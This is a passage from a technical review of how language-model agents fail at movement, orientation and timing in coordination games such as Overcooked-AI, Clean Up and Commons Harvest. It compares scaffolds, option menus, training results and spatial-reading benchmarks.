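# Timing and movement failures of language-model agents in coordination games

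## The games, the two kinds of player and the failures in question

In a coordination game, several characters share a small simulated world, such as a kitchen, a river or an orchard, and each character's score depends on what the others do. Researchers built the best-known games for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves its score through trial and error. They now use the same games to test large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. A language model is helped by being able to read the rules and by its general knowledge, such as what onion soup is. But it often fails at actions a human player would do almost without thinking, such as turning to face a counter or stepping around a partner. These failures may come from the model's limits as a controller or from the software that connects it to the game.

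All of these games advance in ticks. A tick is one update of the game, in which every character makes at most one move. A primitive action is the smallest command a game accepts, such as one step north or a left turn.

### One soup in Overcooked-AI

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game, for studying how trained agents work with people. Two cooks share a kitchen made of square tiles. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 ticks, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, and they aim to deliver as many soups as possible, usually within 400 ticks.

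The six primitive actions are up, down, left, right, "interact" and doing nothing. "Interact" takes an onion from a dispenser, drops one into a pot or puts one down on a counter, depending on the tile in front of the cook. The instructions for language models in *ToM2Vec* (2026) state that a cook must face an object before using it and can hold only one item at a time. One soup therefore takes at least nine interactions (three to pick up onions, three to drop them in, then one each for the dish, the soup and the delivery), with walking and turning in between. Some later set-ups, including the one in Mao and Perrault's *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), add a separate command to start the cooking.

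Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens. Two mainly test movement. Cramped Room is a confined space where the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to travel between opposite corners, so a cook going clockwise can run into one going the other way. The other three test strategy more than movement. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate half with everything needed for a soup, but at different distances, and the pair does best if each takes the jobs that are close at hand. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients on one side and the pots and serving area on the other, so the cooks cannot collide and neither can deliver anything alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the central counter is quicker than carrying them around it, but this shortcut is easy to miss. All five kitchens still depend on movement to some extent, because an agent that cannot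 face a pot will score nothing.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

The other two games come from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) presented in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Each player sees only a window of 11 by 11 tiles, with nine rows ahead and one behind. Players can step in four directions and turn left or right, and an episode normally lasts 1,000 ticks.

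In Clean Up, seven players earn one point for every apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard, but only while a nearby river stays clean enough. Pollution builds up constantly, and the cleaning action reaches only a short distance, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean and earns nothing directly by doing so. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of several such games, give exact rules. The river stays clean for 50 ticks, after which one more tile becomes dirty with probability 0.5 at each tick. If d is the dirty share of the river, the chance of an apple growing back is

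P = α · min(max((d − θ_d) / (θ_r − θ_d), 0), 1)

Growth is highest, at α, when the river is clean, falls linearly as the dirt spreads, and stops once d reaches the depletion threshold θ_d. The restoration threshold θ_r is below θ_d.

In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and an eaten apple can regrow only if others remain within two tiles of it. The chance of regrowth per tick is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none, so a patch that the players eat bare never recovers. Regrowth therefore takes 40 ticks on average beside three apples, but 1,000 ticks, a whole episode, beside a single one.

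Both games are sequential social dilemmas: over many moves, each player is tempted by behaviour that leaves everyone worse off if all adopt it. Guo and colleagues use a formal test. Let N be the number of players, and let R_c(l) and R_d(l) be the average rewards of cooperators and defectors when l players cooperate. A game qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. Everyone cooperating pays better than everyone defecting: R_c(N) > R_d(0).
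2. Cooperating among cooperators pays better than being exploited by defectors: R_c(N) > R_c(0).
3. Defecting pays better than cooperating, R_d(i) > R_c(i), either when few players cooperate ("fear") or when many do ("greed").

To check this, Guo and colleagues mixed trained cooperators and defectors in different proportions. They found greed in Clean Up, where apples grow only if at least three players clean, and beyond that point a player does better by only eating. They found fear in the open version of Commons Harvest, where a single defector who eats the last apple in each patch severely harms everyone else.

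These incentives make scores harder to interpret. In the same work, agents rewarded only for their own apples ended with a mean return of 0 in Clean Up, while agents trained by the same algorithm on a shared reward reached 970. In open Commons Harvest, the figures were 67 and 420. A score of zero in Clean Up can therefore come from selfishness as well as clumsiness, and telling them apart requires looking at the agents' moves. Overcooked-AI scores are easier to interpret in this respect because both cooks receive every point.

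### How a trained policy plays

A trained policy is a neural network that learned to play a game by reinforcement learning in the game itself. The networks Carroll and colleagues trained for Overcooked-AI are tiny by current standards, with three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns on a grid, followed by three ordinary layers of 32 units. Each network's input is 20 grids the size of the kitchen, each marking one kind of fact, such as the player's own position or the location of the dispensers. At every tick, the network processes these grids once and outputs a probability for each of the six actions. This computation involves no text or deliberation and finishes almost instantly.

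The speed comes after a great deal of practice. In one of their training methods, each agent played 5 to 11 million ticks, depending on the kitchen, or about 12,500 to 27,500 episodes of 400 ticks. Each kitchen needed its own network. Early in training, the networks also received extra reward for useful steps, such as placing an onion in a pot, and the researchers gradually reduced this reward to zero. Leibo and colleagues trained larger networks, with built-in memory, for a billion ticks per game.

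Practice on this scale does not guarantee good play. In Melting Pot's own cooking games, no agent did better in training than one choosing actions at random, and policies that do learn a game often play much worse with unfamiliar partners.

### How a language-model agent plays

A language model can play a game only through software that describes the state of the game in text, sends the description to the model and turns the reply into an action. The scaffold is all the software around the model. It includes the code that describes the game, sets which actions the model may choose and stores its memory, as well as any planner that acts for it. A frozen model is a language model used as released, with no training on the game, so only the text it receives can change how it plays.

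In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. At every tick, each agent receives a fixed explanation of the rules and the reply format, followed by a message with its 11-by-11 view, the available actions, its recent steps, what it has seen other players do and its own notes. The model answers in JSON, a structured text format, with one action and at most one change to the notes. If the reply is invalid, the agent stays where it is for that tick, so an observer can mistake a formatting error for a decision to stand still.

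In many scaffolds, the model chooses among options instead of individual steps. An option is a named short behaviour, such as "fetch an onion", that ordinary code carries out as a series of primitive actions. Mao and Perrault use a formal definition in which an option has three parts: the situations in which it may start, the routine that produces the moves, and the condition that ends it. The Overcooked interface in *CollabBench* (2026) is similar, with commands such as `pickup(onion)`, `put_onion_in_pot()` and `wait(x)`.

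One decision logged by Mao and Perrault shows the whole loop. The player was Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained on the game. Four ticks into an episode in Asymmetric Advantages, the text placed it at position (1, 1), facing west. It and its partner each held an onion. Both pots were empty, one four steps away and the other five. A lettered menu gave the model four options, which were to put the onion in either pot or drop it on either of two counters. It had to reply with two lines, one naming the stage of the soup and one giving a letter. It chose the nearer pot, and a planner then worked out the path, the turn and the final interaction. The model also wrongly described the soup as "cooking", but only the letter determined the action. Of the eight decisions recorded from that episode, one broke the two-line format and produced no usable choice.

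### Stepped and real-time games

All the set-ups above are stepped games, which advance only once every agent has chosen its action, so a slow answer has no penalty in the game. A real-time game keeps advancing while an agent is still deciding, so decision latency, the time between an observation and the action chosen from it, matters.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) show the two loops, which differ in two lines of code. In the stepped loop, the game waits while the agent observes, thinks until it has finished, and acts. In the real-time loop, the agent has a limited time to think. If no action is ready when the time runs out, the game applies a default and continues. In their version of Overcooked, the default is to stay idle. They measure time in tokens, the word fragments a model produces, so that the results don't depend on the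 speed of the hardware. When they cut the allowance from 32,000 tokens per tick to 4,000, the average score of an agent that plans at length fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The default action varies between set-ups, and it determines what a late agent does. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the previous command stays active while the model is working, so a character who was running towards an enemy keeps running. In Overcooked, a late cook stands still, possibly in someone's way.

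*GVGAI-LLM* (2025) lists decision times from about 1 second to 166 seconds for language models that are now outdated, against 0.04 seconds for a conventional search program. Newer models can still be slow. GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response, according to *The World Won't Wait*. At that pace, an episode of 400 decisions would take more than two hours, even in a game that waits for each response. With the games paused, the same model beat a faster decision model called Jev in five of six types of game, but that result is weak evidence of how the two would compare if the games kept running. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes freezing the simulator while the model computes as an "evaluation artifact" that can make agents look better than they are.

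### The failures and the two explanations

The simplest failure is a single wrong move, such as interacting with an empty floor tile when the pot is to the left. In a collision, two characters try to enter the same tile or block each other in a corridor. A late action may have been right when the model chose it but wrong by the time the game carried it out.

Joint actions can fail even when each agent plays sensibly. In a handover, one agent starts a task and another must finish it within a limited number of ticks. In Coop Mining, another SocialJax game, gold ore gives a reward only if two to four players mine it within three ticks. Synchronous actions are stricter, succeeding only if the agents act in the same tick.

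The last failure is decline over a long episode, where an agent's play gets worse or a shared resource runs out. In the OpenSocialJax harvest game, Guo and colleagues found that every team eventually used up the apples, including teams of the strongest model.

Agents without a language model fail in some of these ways too. Carroll and colleagues trained networks to imitate human players, and these sometimes got stuck walking into each other. To fix this, they added a rule in the surrounding code that made an agent take a random action after three ticks in the same position. So a collision between two language-model agents is not by itself evidence of a problem specific to language models.

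One explanation for the failures is that the method itself is limited, because a language model that reads a description and returns a decision lacks something the game requires, such as a reliable sense of position or sufficient speed. The other is that the failures are an artifact of the scaffold, meaning that the model could play adequately but a poor description, an awkward set of commands or a bad memory prevents it from doing so. If the same frozen model stops failing once someone rewrites the description or changes the memory, the scaffold was probably the cause. A failure that persists across several reasonable scaffolds and in stronger models suggests a limit of the method, especially if it disappears only after training on the game.

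Mao and Perrault compared Qwen3-4B's performance in three conditions, basing each score on 20 test episodes.

| Condition | Clean Up (apples) | Overcooked-AI (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, primitive actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen model, menu of options | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |
| Trained model, menu of options | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |

In Commons Harvest, the menu alone accounts for most of the improvement. In the other two games, it barely helps until the model is also trained. The Commons Harvest result doesn't establish that the failure was an artifact of how the game was presented, because the menu also makes the task easier. Code removes the options that cannot work, sometimes using information from outside the agent's own view, and a planner handles all movement. The result shows that the frozen model can pick a sensible goal from a list, but not whether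 it could have steered to that goal if the game had been described better. The model is also very small, and a larger one might need less help.

The same caution applies to late actions. Pausing the clock removes them all, but only by changing the game. It is more informative to keep the game running, change the scaffold and see whether the same model can then act in time.

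## Choosing single moves: misread positions and repeated actions

An agent with unlimited time can still choose the wrong move. To use an object in one of these games, it has to know its position and which way it is facing, find the target relative to itself, and put the turns, steps and interaction in the right order. A mistake often changes nothing in the game, so the agent receives nearly the same description at the next tick and may repeat the mistake.

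The rules for turning differ between games. In Overcooked-AI, movement commands also turn the cook, according to the instructions in *ToM2Vec*. To use a pot on its left, a cook facing up has to press left, which turns it without moving it because the pot blocks the way, and then interact. In the versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest by Guo and colleagues, players move north, south, east or west without changing the direction they face. A player can walk north while facing west, but needs a separate turn before firing north. The order of coordinates also varies, with some prompts giving the row first and others the column. A frozen model has to learn all of these rules from the prompt.

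### The Clean Up trace

Mao and Perrault gave a frozen Qwen3-4B a text description of Clean Up and asked it to reply with one of nine letters, A to I, each standing for a primitive action such as a step, a turn or firing the cleaning beam. At the first tick of one episode, the prompt placed the agent at (14, 9), facing west. The prompt listed 13 visible patches of dirt, the nearest five steps away at (13, 5) and (15, 5), and gave the river's direction as north.

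The second number is the row, and rows are numbered from the north, so the dirt was four rows north of the agent and one column to the side. The agent was facing west, so it needed to turn right to face north, walk until the dirt was within the beam's short reach, and fire. Instead, the model described the river as dirty and chose the letter I, which fired the cleaning beam west into open sand.

The same thing happened throughout the test. Five episodes with seven agents and 150 ticks each gave 5,250 calls to the model. It chose the cleaning beam in 95.8% of them (about 5,030) and no action in 4.2% (about 220). Because it never turned or took a step, the agents could not have collected any apples, even beside a clean river, and the team scored zero.

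Mao and Perrault describe two failures here. One is "spatial hallucination", where the model chooses an action without checking preconditions such as facing north. The other is "mode collapse", where the model's answers have narrowed to a single letter. Mode collapse explains more of the results, because the model also fired when the prompt reported no visible dirt. A model that always gives the same letter would fire into the sand whether or not it had worked out where north was, so the trace does not prove that the model misread its position.

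They attribute the collapse to the model picking the action whose name best fits a dirty river, which is plausible. They found elsewhere that models tend to favour the letter A, but that tendency cannot explain a preference for I. Renaming the actions or shuffling their letters would test the action-name explanation directly. The reply format may also have contributed, because its two short lines left the model no room to work out the turn in writing.

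The same model repeated a single action less often in Overcooked-AI, where it chose "east" in 58.8% of its decisions, but it still delivered nothing. Three other small models also scored zero in all three games when they had to choose primitive actions.

Trained policies can get stuck in repetition too. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when human partners in Cramped Room did something unexpected, such as leaving plates on several counters, the trained agents stood still in corners or kept picking up the same onion and putting it back. But those agents could cook in familiar conditions, whereas the frozen models failed from the first tick.

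### Why training on primitive actions failed

Mao and Perrault then trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning while it continued to choose primitive actions. Their method plays a group of complete episodes, called rollouts, and compares the scores. The advantage of rollout k measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

Â_k = (R_k − μ) / σ

Here R_k is the team's total reward in rollout k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

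For Clean Up, each group had four rollouts. Suppose the teams collect 0, 0, 0 and 4 apples. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73. The three rollouts without apples each get an advantage of (0 − 1) / 1.73 = −0.58, and the fourth gets (4 − 1) / 1.73 = 1.73. Every action in the fourth rollout gets this same advantage, so all of them become more likely, including any useless ones.

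Now suppose all four teams collect nothing. Every reward equals the mean, so each rollout's numerator is zero, and so is σ. Programs usually add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes all four advantages zero. The model therefore learns nothing from these four episodes about which actions are better.

The frozen model never turned in 5,250 decisions, and a group of four Clean Up rollouts contains only 4,200 (4 rollouts × 7 agents × 150 ticks), so a whole round of training could easily pass without a turn. Training can directly reinforce only the actions a model has tried. Even if an agent did turn, the rollout would score above zero only if agents also reached the river, cleaned enough of it and walked to the orchard.

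The trained model still scored zero in all three games. Its use of the cleaning beam rose from 95.8% to 98.4%, and its use of "east" in Overcooked-AI rose from 58.8% to 60.2%. According to Mao and Perrault, these rates rose because only sampled actions receive a gradient, the signal that adjusts the model, so training strengthens whatever the model already prefers.

However, groups whose rollouts all score zero cannot cause this increase, because their advantages are all zero. Mao and Perrault write that returns were "nearly always zero", so the increase may have come from rare groups with unequal scores. In those groups, nearly all the rewarded actions would have been the model's usual choice. The increases are also small and come from a single training run. There is stronger evidence that training failed to move the model away from its preferred action.

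The experiment does not show that language models can't learn primitive actions, because the models may have lacked early feedback. Mao and Perrault rewarded only apples and deliveries, while Carroll and colleagues gave their networks extra reward for useful steps. Mao and Perrault's models did learn from the same sparse reward once they could choose from a menu of options. Training them on primitive actions with rewards for intermediate steps would show whether the obstacle was the model or the lack of early feedback.

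### Coordinates, character grids and images

A scaffold can present the scene in several ways. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) distinguishes Cartesian descriptions, which list coordinates, from topographic ones, which draw the grid in characters or words. Vision-language models can also receive an image.

The model has to do different work for each format. With coordinates, it has to subtract one position from another and remember which way the axes run. With a character grid, it has to count characters within a line and count lines up or down, even though it receives the text as one long sequence in which vertically adjacent tiles are far apart. With an image, it has to count tiles by sight.

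Agents can choose harmful moves when they miscount their position on a grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows two episodes in which an agent had to walk around lava drawn in a character grid. In one, it went down, moved right until it had passed the last lava tile, and went up to the goal. In the other, it misjudged its column and moved up, which ended the episode with a penalty of 51 points. *GVGAI-LLM* reports similar errors in other grid games, with models swapping rows and columns or reversing up and down. Two prompt changes were meant to reduce these errors. One labels each object with its row and column, and the other makes the model state what lies in each adjacent direction before it moves.

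In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested reading the board separately from applying the rules. They gave seven models the same boards, as images and as character grids, from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goals. In one test, the models had to give the row and column of a marked tile. In another, they were given a board and one move, and had to say whether the player would walk, push a box or be blocked in one of three ways. Random guessing would score less than 3% on the first test and 20% on the second.

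The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. The "ruler" is a set of row and column numbers printed along the edge of the image.

| Model | Reasons in writing first | Locate a tile: image | Locate a tile: image with ruler | Locate a tile: text | Predict one move: image | Predict one move: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | No | 11.2 | 82.9 | 24.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 |
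| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | No | 29.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Yes | 23.3 | 75.4 | 83.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6.1 | Yes | 89.7 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Yes | 97.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The ruler made a large difference to the three Qwen models, which could read printed numbers but not count the tiles. Three quarters of the 32-billion-parameter model's errors on images were off by one tile, which in these games is the difference between facing a pot and facing the counter beside it. The ruler also improved play. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking saw the board again after every few moves, it solved 18.7% of Sokoban levels with the ruler and 5.8% without it. Adding labels to the picture reduced this part of the failure without changing the model, so this part comes from the scaffold.

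Labels did not fix every error. Given the board as text, the two Instruct models predicted the result of a move little better than chance. They rarely predicted a blocked move, although 60% of the moves were blocked. Zhang and colleagues then removed the board and told each model what was in the two tiles ahead of the player. Accuracy rose to 96.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 98.3% for the larger one. Both models could apply the rules, but they could not find the relevant tiles from the player's position and the direction of the move. This weakness would make an agent walk into walls, and more than a third of the moves in the smaller model's plans did hit a wall or an immovable box.

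Training also affected models differently. Zhang and colleagues trained only the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about reading boards. Its accuracy at locating tiles in images rose to 90.8%, and its accuracy at predicting moves from images rose from 50.0% to 89.3%, although none of the questions were about moves. After training on the same questions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct could locate every tile, but its predictions did not improve. They improved only after it was trained on 20,000 examples of single moves with the correct answers, which raised its accuracy on text from 22.0% to 98.7%.

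This result helps interpret the failed training in Clean Up. A modest-sized language model can learn what a single move does if every example includes the answer. But predicting a move's effect is easier than choosing a move, and the trained model solved almost no Sokoban levels.

Other comparisons also favour explicit coordinates, at least on large boards. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trained models on maps of up to 6 by 6 tiles and tested them on maps of up to 10 by 10. Models that both received and reasoned in coordinates did best on the larger maps. Drawing the grid may add little to a prompt that already works. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) tested a method that adds corrections of earlier mistakes to the prompt. On a 10-by-10 grid, early success was 21% with a character grid and 15% without one,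 but the best results were nearly equal, at 39% and 37%.

In *Theory of Space* (2026), models did about as well as chance at judging from images which way an object was facing, though they could often keep track of their own position and orientation. An Overcooked picture shows both cooks from outside, so a model that receives only the picture has to read even its own facing direction from it. Training on images doesn't reliably help with text grids. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) compared text-only models with vision-language models from the same families on navigation tasks. The vision version was better in the Mistral family, worse in the Qwen family and about equal in the Llama family.

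Models that recognise the kitchen more accurately do not always play better. *VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen vision-language models, all now outdated, in Overcooked, and scored their play on a scale where random actions get 0 and a near-perfect player gets 100. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised what was in the kitchen most accurately (72.9%) but scored −0.5 for play. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest play score, 17.1, with a recognition accuracy of only 54.5%. Eleven of the fifteen models scored 2 or less for play. In three other games, replacing the images with text improved results only slightly.

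The Clean Up trace supports the same conclusion. Its prompt already gave exact coordinates, the facing direction and the direction of the river, so switching from pictures to text would not have helped.

### How far the errors shrink in larger models

Mao and Perrault tested only models of at most 4 billion parameters, so the zero scores they report cannot show that language models in general fail at primitive actions. In the Sokoban tests, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted almost every move correctly, although their boards were smaller than the other models'. Their remaining failures came mostly from planning. Of their 140 failed interactive episodes, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

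Model size is only part of the explanation. With text boards, the Instruct models' accuracy at locating a tile rose from 24.6% at 8 billion parameters to 81.2% at 32 billion, but their accuracy at predicting a move rose only from 22.0% to 28.7%. When Zhang and colleagues asked the larger model for a complete Sokoban plan, it also always repeated a short cycle of actions until it reached the length limit.

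Written reasoning made a much larger difference. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, predicted 85.7% of moves correctly with reasoning and 22.3% without it on the same boards. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Overcooked, where all four models that scored above 10 were reasoning models. The two strongest models in the Sokoban tests also reason before answering, so their high scores cannot be attributed to size alone. However, reasoning takes time, so it is less useful in a real-time game.

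Larger models still make some spatial errors. GPT-6.1 located only 43.3% of tiles in mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, but 88.8% with the ruler. *MARBLE* (2025), a set of spatial puzzles, classified the failures of two larger models that received the puzzle state as symbols. Errors in working out the effect of a move accounted for 32.4% of Gemma-4-31B's failures and 44.4% of Kimi's, though these shares don't show how often the models made such errors overall. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that even frontier models did poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often retraced their steps unnecessarily.

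Small models can also score when choosing single moves. In Guo and colleagues' harvest game, Qwen3.5-4B chose one primitive action per tick and earned 8.4 points per agent, compared with 13.5 for the best model. It did better than a simple program that ate apples as fast as possible. Walking onto an apple was also enough to score in Mao and Perrault's version of Commons Harvest, but their frozen models collected none.

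The prompt may explain part of the difference. At every tick, Guo and colleagues list what each available action would do, such as which tile a step leads to or whether a beam would hit anything. In the Clean Up trace, such a list would have shown that firing west would hit nothing. The code works out where each action leads, so the model only has to read the result. But Qwen3.5-4B is also newer and could write up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each action. Testing one model with and without the list, and with and without reasoning, would separate these effects.

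Agents still repeated actions under these better conditions. In the cleaning game by Guo and colleagues, players make a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order, and picking up another basic tool usually undoes it. Qwen3.5-4B needed about 21 pick-ups for each working tool, when two are normally enough. In 53% of cases, the tool it made was the one it had just lost. It did learn to clean, but slowly. In the first trial of 400 ticks, the team cleared its first patch of dirt at tick 324 on average, and in later trials at about tick 63.

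## Choosing named behaviours while a planner does the moving

Letting the model choose named behaviours avoids most wrong turns and miscounted tiles, because ordinary code does the moving. A good score is therefore little evidence of whether the model could have steered by itself, but a bad score shows that movement was not the only obstacle.

### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the three-part definition that Mao and Perrault use, and wrote an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

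- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each primitive action while the option is running.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches.

For example, the option "put the held onion in the pot at (4, 2)" can start in any state where the cook holds an onion and can reach that pot. These states are its initiation set. Its policy moves the cook along the shortest route, turns the cook if necessary and interacts with the pot. In Mao and Perrault's version, the termination probability β is always 0 or 1, and it becomes 1 when the option has succeeded, failed or run out of time. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one tick.

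With a single agent, options turn the game into a semi-Markov decision process, in which each choice can last a different number of ticks. If option o starts in state s and runs for k ticks, its value is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards at those ticks, s′ is the state in which the option ends, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from there, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

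This no longer works once there are two cooks. Suppose one starts a 4-tick walk to a pot while the other starts a 9-tick trip to fetch a dish. After 4 ticks the first cook has to choose again, but the second is still walking. Their options end at different times, so it is unclear at which tick to stop counting the reward. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, solve this by keeping the tick-by-tick game and tracking each agent's option separately. When an agent's option ends, it picks a new one, while its partner continues any option that hasn't ended. They call this a macro-action decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. "Macro-action" is another word for an option, and the rest of the name means that each agent decides for itself from an incomplete view of the game.

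Amato and colleagues point out that a team's best policy using a fixed set of options may score lower than its best policy using primitive actions, because the set may lack the moves that a situation calls for. Adding every primitive action to the set removes this loss but makes the problem at least as hard as the original. Their agents also coordinate only when they choose options. Two cooks who meet in a corridor mid-walk have to rely on the code that is moving them.

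In *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2020) trained neural networks to choose options in problems of this kind. Mao and Perrault used a small language model in the same role.

### How the menu is built

Much of the vocabulary in Mao and Perrault's menu, such as "go to (x, y)", follows Mosquera and colleagues, who had tested frozen models in Melting Pot. The menu takes four steps to build.

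1. **Drafting.** Claude Opus 4.8 reads the game's source code and writes a library of options. For each one it specifies when the option appears, how code carries it out, when it ends, and a test of whether it did what its name promises. The prompt forbids any strategy or rules about when an option is sensible, so "start cooking" appears at first even beside an empty pot.
2. **Random play.** A simple program plays the game by choosing at random from this unfiltered menu. For Overcooked-AI it played 2,000 episodes alone and 2,000 in pairs, about 550,000 decisions, in around 70 seconds on one processor core. A log records what the cook was holding, the state of the target and whether the option worked.
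3. **Filtering.** A fixed algorithm looks for conditions under which an option always fails. It tries every single condition and every pair, and adopts a filter if it covers at least five failures and not one success. The log contained 31,887 failed attempts to start cooking in an empty pot and no successful one, so the menu now hides that option.
4. **Assembly.** At each decision, code lists every option once for each possible target, hides those that match a filter and shuffles the letters, because models tend to favour A.

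In the logged decision from Asymmetric Advantages, the model was left to choose from a menu that included the two pots and two counters. Picking up an onion was not listed because the cook already had one, and starting to cook was not listed because both pots were empty. The counters stayed on the menu because the cook can drop an onion there, even if it rarely helps.

The model chose the pot at (4, 2). A counter at (2, 1) blocked the cook's direct way east from (1, 1), so the shortest route was one step south and two steps east. The last step left the cook facing the pot, ready to interact. The model's one-letter answer replaced four primitive actions that had to be in the right order. If the model had kept answering "east", as the frozen model usually did when it had to choose primitive actions, the cook would have pushed against the counter and stayed where it was.

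Errors in the scaffold can look like errors by the model. An early version of the library offered each cook only the nearest serving station. For one cook in Asymmetric Advantages, that station was in the other half of the kitchen, behind the counters. Every attempt to deliver failed for lack of a path, so no model could have delivered a soup from that position, although the cook could have reached another station further away. In another early version, the test for putting an onion in a pot checked only whether the number of onions had gone up. When the partner dropped one in, the log recorded a success for a cook who was still walking, and these false successes then blocked correct filters.

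### What each part contributes

Mao and Perrault tested Qwen3-4B in six conditions to separate the effects of the menu and the training. The full method gives each agent its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the model's original weights stay the same. Each score is an average over 20 test episodes, with the standard deviation where Mao and Perrault report one.

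| Condition | Clean Up (apples) | Overcooked-AI, Asymmetric Advantages (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, primitive actions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trained, primitive actions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen, menu | 0.00 | 0.20 ± 0.51 | 76.63 ± 18.24 |
| Trained, free-form compound actions | 59.70 ± 47.66 | 0.00 | 91.74 ± 16.49 |
| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 ± 0.45 | 2.25 ± 1.59 | 90.44 ± 18.19 |
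| Trained, menu, separate adapters (full method) | 93.25 ± 16.84 | 6.80 ± 1.89 | 95.68 ± 15.63 |

The menu helps the frozen model so much in Commons Harvest because a player who picks any apple from the list will reach it and eat it. The table has no row for a player choosing at random from the same menu, so it is hard to tell how much the model's own choices add.

In Clean Up and Overcooked-AI, the frozen model still failed when the planner did all the moving. Models this small also choose badly between sensible options, a problem that their poor movement had hidden. Mao and Perrault saw the same weakness when building the filters. When they replaced the random player with a frozen language model, it kept to such a narrow set of choices that it never reached dishes or deliveries. Its log produced 2 filters, compared with 36 from random play, at about 400 times the cost.

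The free-form condition keeps the named behaviours and the planner but removes the menu. The model writes a JSON command giving the type of action and its target, and code carries it out if it is valid. In Overcooked-AI the model scored zero even after training, because it often wrote commands that were impossible or had no effect. In Clean Up it collected 59.70 apples, though results varied hugely between episodes. Mao and Perrault attribute "any non-zero return" on the harder games to the menu, but the Clean Up result contradicts this. There, named behaviours and training were enough to score, and the menu made the score higher and steadier.

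This condition also combines two changes, removing both the filters and the need to pick a letter from a list. Testing a lettered menu without filters would show which change matters more.

The shared adapter tests whether the agents need to differ from each other. In Clean Up, some players have to clean while others eat, but with one set of weights all seven tended to do the same thing. The team occasionally reached about 55 apples during training and then fell back. In Overcooked-AI, agents with the shared adapter made a third as many deliveries as those trained with the full method. In Commons Harvest, where nobody needs a special role, they collected 5 fewer apples than with the full method, a gap of about one standard error that could easily be chance.

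Mao and Perrault also credit the menu with shortening the chain of decisions that training has to learn from. This is plausible for Clean Up and Commons Harvest, where the model made a choice on only about 40% of ticks. In Overcooked-AI it made one on 71% of ticks, so an average option lasted 1.4 ticks. That slight shortening can hardly explain the rise from 0 to 6.80 deliveries, and the filters and meaningful names probably did more.

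These comparisons use a single training run per condition, and the standard deviations measure only variation between test episodes. Mao and Perrault repeated the full method with five random seeds and obtained similar averages of 92.85 apples, 6.21 deliveries and 85.41 apples. Three other small models also learned all three games. But Mao and Perrault did not repeat the other conditions, so an unlucky training run could partly explain why the shared adapter did so badly in Clean Up.

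The table also comes from an earlier version of the scaffold, in which people selected the filters by hand and could have slipped in advice about how to play well. The five-seed runs used the automatic filters and scored about the same, so the full method does not seem to depend on hand selection. There is no similar check for the frozen model with a menu.

The menus may also depend on information that the agent cannot see. Amato and colleagues restrict options to what the agent observes, whereas Mao and Perrault's code computes the available options centrally and may use information outside the agent's view. In Clean Up, a player sees only a small window of the map, so it can learn something about the rest when an option appears or disappears. This matters less in Overcooked-AI, where the prompt already gives the positions of the pots and the partner.

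### Earlier cooks with a planner: ProAgent

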